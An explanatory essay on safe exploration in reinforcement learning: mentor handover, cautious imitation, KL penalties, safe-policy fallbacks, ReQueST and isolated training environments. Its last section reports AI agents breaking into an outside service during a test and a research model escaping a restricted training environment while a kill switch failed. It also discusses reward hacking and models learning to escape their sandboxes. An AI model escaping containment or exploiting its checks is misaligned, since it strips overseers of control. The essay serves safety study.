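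### Competitors who keep exploring

A developer could instead accept a less capable system. This makes its own product safer, but protects everyone else much less if customers switch to a competitor that kept using reinforcement learning. If Ivanov's estimate applied to a developer that froze all its methods outside pretraining, that developer would fall behind by about 7 points a year, which over three years is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

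A developer that gives up reinforcement learning might also help its competitors, because it would put more effort into its base model to compensate. If it published that model or somebody stole it, others could add reinforcement learning and get a system more capable than any they could have built alone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher.

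Larsen and colleagues argue that under any limit on AI development, companies can keep discovering improvements they aren't allowed to use, so progress could be very fast if the limit ends or somebody breaks it. They think a delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that lifting a limit gradually may avoid a sudden jump. The same reasoning applies to a developer that postpones reinforcement learning until it has better ways of checking its rewards.

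An agreement between developers would reduce the disadvantage of forgoing exploration, but if it covered only one kind of training, developers would shift effort to the other. Ivanov estimates that, if open models are a good guide, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov also estimates, on the same basis, that freezing everything except pretraining would roughly halve it, and that banning only reinforcement learning would slow it less.

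Developers have accepted smaller delays without such an agreement. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improving AI. At the rate of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites for the leading models, a six-week delay amounts to about two points of progress.

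## What lies between free exploration and none?

A developer can limit exploration instead of giving it up, as clinical trials and DAgger do. Researchers have also designed agents that leave exploration to a trusted mentor, and others that explore outward from a policy already known to be safe. Language-model developers mostly let their models explore freely, but inside simulated or isolated environments where mistakes should do no harm.

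### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated. In the same paper, they proposed an alternative called Mentee. When Mentee has a lot to learn, a mentor takes over and Mentee watches.

Mentee keeps two sets of beliefs, one about how the world works and one about how the mentor behaves. Before each step, it estimates how much these beliefs would change if the mentor acted for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

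Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of Mentee handing over to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Handovers become rarer because Mentee has a limited amount to learn. If it starts with 100 bits of uncertainty and each handover removes 0.1 bits on average, the expected number of handovers is at most 1,000.

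An approximate version of Mentee ran in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. About a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also beat three agents of the kind covered by the earlier theorem, which explored until they fell into traps.

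A mentor could instead let the agent act and veto anything dangerous, which would interrupt the agent less. Cohen and colleagues think this works only if the mentor can recognise the danger. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them, and they might not see the problem if an agent began one.

Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still cause a disaster by generalising badly, and the plan with the highest expected reward may include an action nobody has tried. The comparison with the mentor is also lenient, because it starts from whatever state Mentee has reached, even if that state is a trap.

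### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a more cautious learner that only imitates. It starts with many models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices. It sets aside the least plausible models, then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to act instead.

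Suppose three models of the physician remain plausible.

| Insulin dose | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Double | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten times | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the physician | – | – | – | 15% |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models equally would give the tenfold dose to one patient in 300. The cautious imitator never gives it without asking. If one of the models describes the physician correctly, the cautious imitator can't choose any dose by itself more often than the physician would.

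The designer sets a threshold $\alpha$, and the imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all others at least as plausible. With a smaller $\alpha$, the imitator keeps more models, so it is safer but asks more often. If the correct model started with weight $w$, the chance that the imitator ever excludes it is at most $\alpha/w$.

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. The bound on requests is

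$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum covers infinitely many steps, so it is finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. The total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a probability that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ satisfies a bound of this kind and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 2 million in the first trillion.

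Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each client wanted a particular mix of restaurants and left if the recommendations clearly didn't match it. The imitator considered about 531,000 models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client ever left.

If the imitator started by treating all those models as equally likely, the theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$. So the theorem shows that requests eventually become rare, but the limit is too large to help estimate when.

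A second theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause something that the demonstrator would almost never cause, but this limit is also very loose. With the travel agent's settings, it is meaningful only for events whose probability under the demonstrator starts with more than ten quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. But if the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator never does it either, as long as the correct model remains in the set.

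All of this assumes that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic but hope that a close match would be enough.

### Repairing the KL penalty

The KL penalty is unreliable when the base model is an ordinary imitator, because such a model can't rule out everything a trusted person would never do. In their later paper on this problem, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the base model instead.

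Write $\nu$ for the cautious imitator, $\mu$ for the trusted person and $\pi$ for the policy in training. As long as the correct model remains in the set, $\nu(a)\le\mu(a)$ for every action. The KL divergence is an average of $\ln(\pi/\nu)$, which gets larger as $\nu$ gets smaller, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

A policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. Staying close to an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this. In the insulin example, the tenfold dose now carries an infinite penalty because two plausible models give it zero probability.

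However, a policy that always acts without help soon exhausts its allowance for diverging from the imitator. The imitator in the table gives only 85% of its probability to doses, so any policy that always picks a dose itself diverges by at least 0.16 nats per decision and would use up a total allowance of 10 nats in about 60 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act and ask a person. They expect this to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but it could prevent a system from reaching its full potential.

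### Recognising unfamiliar situations

If there are only finitely many situations, an agent can follow a simpler rule, which Vanessa Kosoy studied in 2019. It takes an action in a situation only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. According to Plaut and colleagues, such an agent can still approach the best possible reward if the mentor always acts safely and has some chance of picking the best action. The rule is less useful for tasks like surgery or driving, where exactly the same situation hardly ever occurs twice.

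Plaut and colleagues, who described the "Heaven or Hell" problem, wanted an agent that could apply a mentor's advice to similar situations. Their agent starts with no knowledge. At each step, it predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help before acting. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

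This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. Formally, the harm from doing in situation $s$ what the mentor would do in situation $s'$ must be at most a constant times the distance between them. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the agent would need a distance measure that put the two spots far apart. The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Without that assumption, many small risks can add up to near-certain catastrophe, no matter how safe the mentor is.

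Under these assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the agent asks for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. This standard is stricter than Mentee's because the agent and the mentor are compared from the same starting point, so any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap counts against it.

The guarantee gets much weaker as situations become more complicated. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the limit on requests over $T$ decisions grows as

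$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The table shows what this means if we leave out the constants in the bound.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Requests as a share of the first million decisions | Decisions before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

The agent needs a past request near almost every situation it might meet. On a line one metre long, ten requests are enough to put one every 10 cm. A one-metre square takes 100, and the ten-dimensional equivalent takes ten billion. The limit on how far the agent's total reward can fall short of the mentor's grows at a similar rate.

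Plaut and colleagues suggest that the agent could make considerably fewer requests if it started with a set of records. It would then learn familiar cases from this human data and ask only about situations the data don't cover.

### Why large models don't work this way yet

Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, so their situation is closer to the table's last row than to its first. Useful differences between texts may involve far fewer dimensions, but nobody knows how to measure them reliably. The algorithm needs exact distances, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

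The cautious imitator has to track how plausible each of an enormous number of models is, which no computer can do for models of human writing. Mentee has the same difficulty with its beliefs about the world. Even on the small grid, its designers had to approximate its planning and limit it to six steps ahead.

A developer could train several networks and have the system ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. The networks would have to cover every plausible way the demonstrator might behave, and networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained to be cautious in this sense.

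Smaller systems already use rougher versions of the idea. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe experiments, including one on driving, in which an imitator asks for help when its estimated error is too high. One version then keeps asking until the estimate falls well below that level, because a person can help more easily for one long stretch than at scattered moments. In these experiments, imitators could do well with limited help, but all the environments restarted after a failure.

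### Exploring outward from a safe policy

A mentor isn't always available, especially for a machine that makes 60 decisions a second. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mentor with a policy that performs poorly but is safe. A developer can get such a policy from a simulator or by training offline on records. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, lets a learning policy act for as long as the safe policy could still take over in time.

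Before each action, SOOPER pessimistically estimates the safety cost of taking it and then handing control to the safe policy, and adds this to the cost so far. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already used 4. If the estimate for a shortcut is 3, plus 2 for uncertainty, the total is 9, so the robot may take it. If the ground is unfamiliar and uncertainty adds 5 instead, the total is 12, so the safe policy takes over.

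The uncertainty is measured by how much a group of neural networks disagree when predicting what will happen next. SOOPER penalizes disagreement when acting in the real world but rewards it when planning inside the learned model, which steers the learning policy toward places where it can learn something. A simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, and its final reward is a low estimate of what the safe policy would go on to collect. This encourages the learning policy to find routes where the safe policy doesn't need to take over. As SOOPER collects data, the networks agree more and the safe policy takes over less often.

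Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every round of learning, while the average reward approaches the best that any safe policy could earn. The proof requires that the starting policy is safe, that the world changes smoothly, and that the networks' uncertainty is never too small.

One test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy was trained in a simulator, and the car then learned by driving. Across five repeats, the car eventually earned about twice the safe policy's reward, and its measured safety penalty stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the safe policy had trained on.

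This is good evidence that a robot can explore in the real world without leaving its safety budget. But the budget limits only the average across runs, so a single run can still go badly, and the car was reset after each run. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limits on particular dangerous situations as open problems. A safe fallback is also easier to find for a toy car than for a language model halfway through changing a company's database, where even stopping could do damage.

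### Collecting data at the edge

SOOPER's policy changes as it learns, so a developer can't test the final behaviour in advance. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an exploring policy entirely offline and then freezing it. While doing its normal job, the deployed policy also visits the edge of the familiar region, and the developer uses the new data in the next round of offline training. An ordinary pessimistic policy would avoid the edge and collect little that the developer didn't already know.

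Simply rewarding the policy for being at the edge doesn't work, because it goes to one spot there and stops. Roknilamouki and colleagues instead use a map that gives each situation an uncertainty $U(s)$, and add a reward for each movement $\Delta_s$:

$$\alpha(s)\,\langle\nabla U(s),\Delta_s\rangle+\beta(s)\,\langle W\nabla U(s),\Delta_s\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards greater uncertainty. The weight $\alpha$ is positive in familiar territory and negative beyond the edge, so the first term draws the agent to a chosen level of uncertainty from either side. The matrix $W$ turns the gradient sideways, and $\beta$ is largest at the edge, so the second term rewards the agent for moving along the edge. The second term is necessary because rewards for changes in uncertainty alone cancel out whenever the agent returns to its starting point.

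In a simulated task on a flat surface, the agent went to the edge of an uncertain region and travelled along it without going deep inside, while still heading for its goal. The researchers had written the uncertainty map themselves, so the test shows that the reward produces the intended movement, but not that a real system could locate the edge. The method assumes that the map never understates the gap between the simulator and the real world, which the usual ways of estimating uncertainty don't guarantee without careful calibration.

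The edge may also be harder to cover when situations have more dimensions. On a flat surface, the edge is a line, and an agent can follow all of it. If the edge were a sphere, the same reward could keep an agent circling at one latitude forever.

### Exploring in imagination

An agent can also explore inside a model of the world, where a crash does no harm. DeepMind researchers used this approach to teach an agent about dangers it had never encountered. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes their method, ReQueST, which first uses random behaviour or safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the world responds to actions.

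ReQueST uses the model to generate hypothetical behaviour, which a person then scores. Some of this behaviour is what the current reward model rates highest, so the person can spot reward hacking before any agent has acted on it. Some is what the reward model rates lowest, which helps train it on dangerous situations. The rest is unusual or hard for the reward model to score. An agent uses the reward model to act only once the person is satisfied with it.

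In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but right beside it in the test. Agents trained by earlier methods had gone straight to the goal in training and never learned about the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. ReQueST's crash rate fell to zero once enough of its questions had been answered. It also did much better than the earlier methods in a car-racing video game. In both experiments, a program answered the questions in place of a person.

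Leike and Reddy note that a good model of the world can be hard to get, and they had tested the method only in simple simulations. A model trained only on safe demonstrations also has to predict what a crash looks like without examples of one. An agent that learns from a wrong prediction may be unprepared for the real danger, much as a robot can learn to exploit errors in its simulator.

### Exploring behind walls

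A language model learning to program can practise on real software, so its developer needs an isolated computer more than a simulator. Such isolation failed more than once at OpenAI in 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company stopped a major training run and kept many other jobs on hold until it could move them to better-protected systems. It prioritized moving its safety research and began to monitor more of what its models do with tools.

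Under the new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That gives people little time to investigate, but a group of fast agents can do a lot in an hour, so the rule does more to limit how long an incident lasts than to prevent one.

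On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network controls. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1 with environments cut off from the internet.

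OpenAI then made this a general rule. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that they use a stored copy of the web instead.

Training on a stored copy of the web is a sensible compromise. A model can still learn to search and read web pages, but it can't change them or send anything to the people who run them. It gets no practice with websites that respond to what it does, so it will face some distribution shift when it first uses the live web.

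Isolation differs from the other ways of limiting exploration because what the model learns can help it escape. A chess program can't find a way out of chess, but a model rewarded for solving computer problems may discover that escaping its isolation is another such problem. Each improvement in the model is therefore a reason to test the isolation again.

Even perfect isolation protects people only during training. It lets a developer test a new policy directly before release, but the released model keeps any cheating it learned in training.
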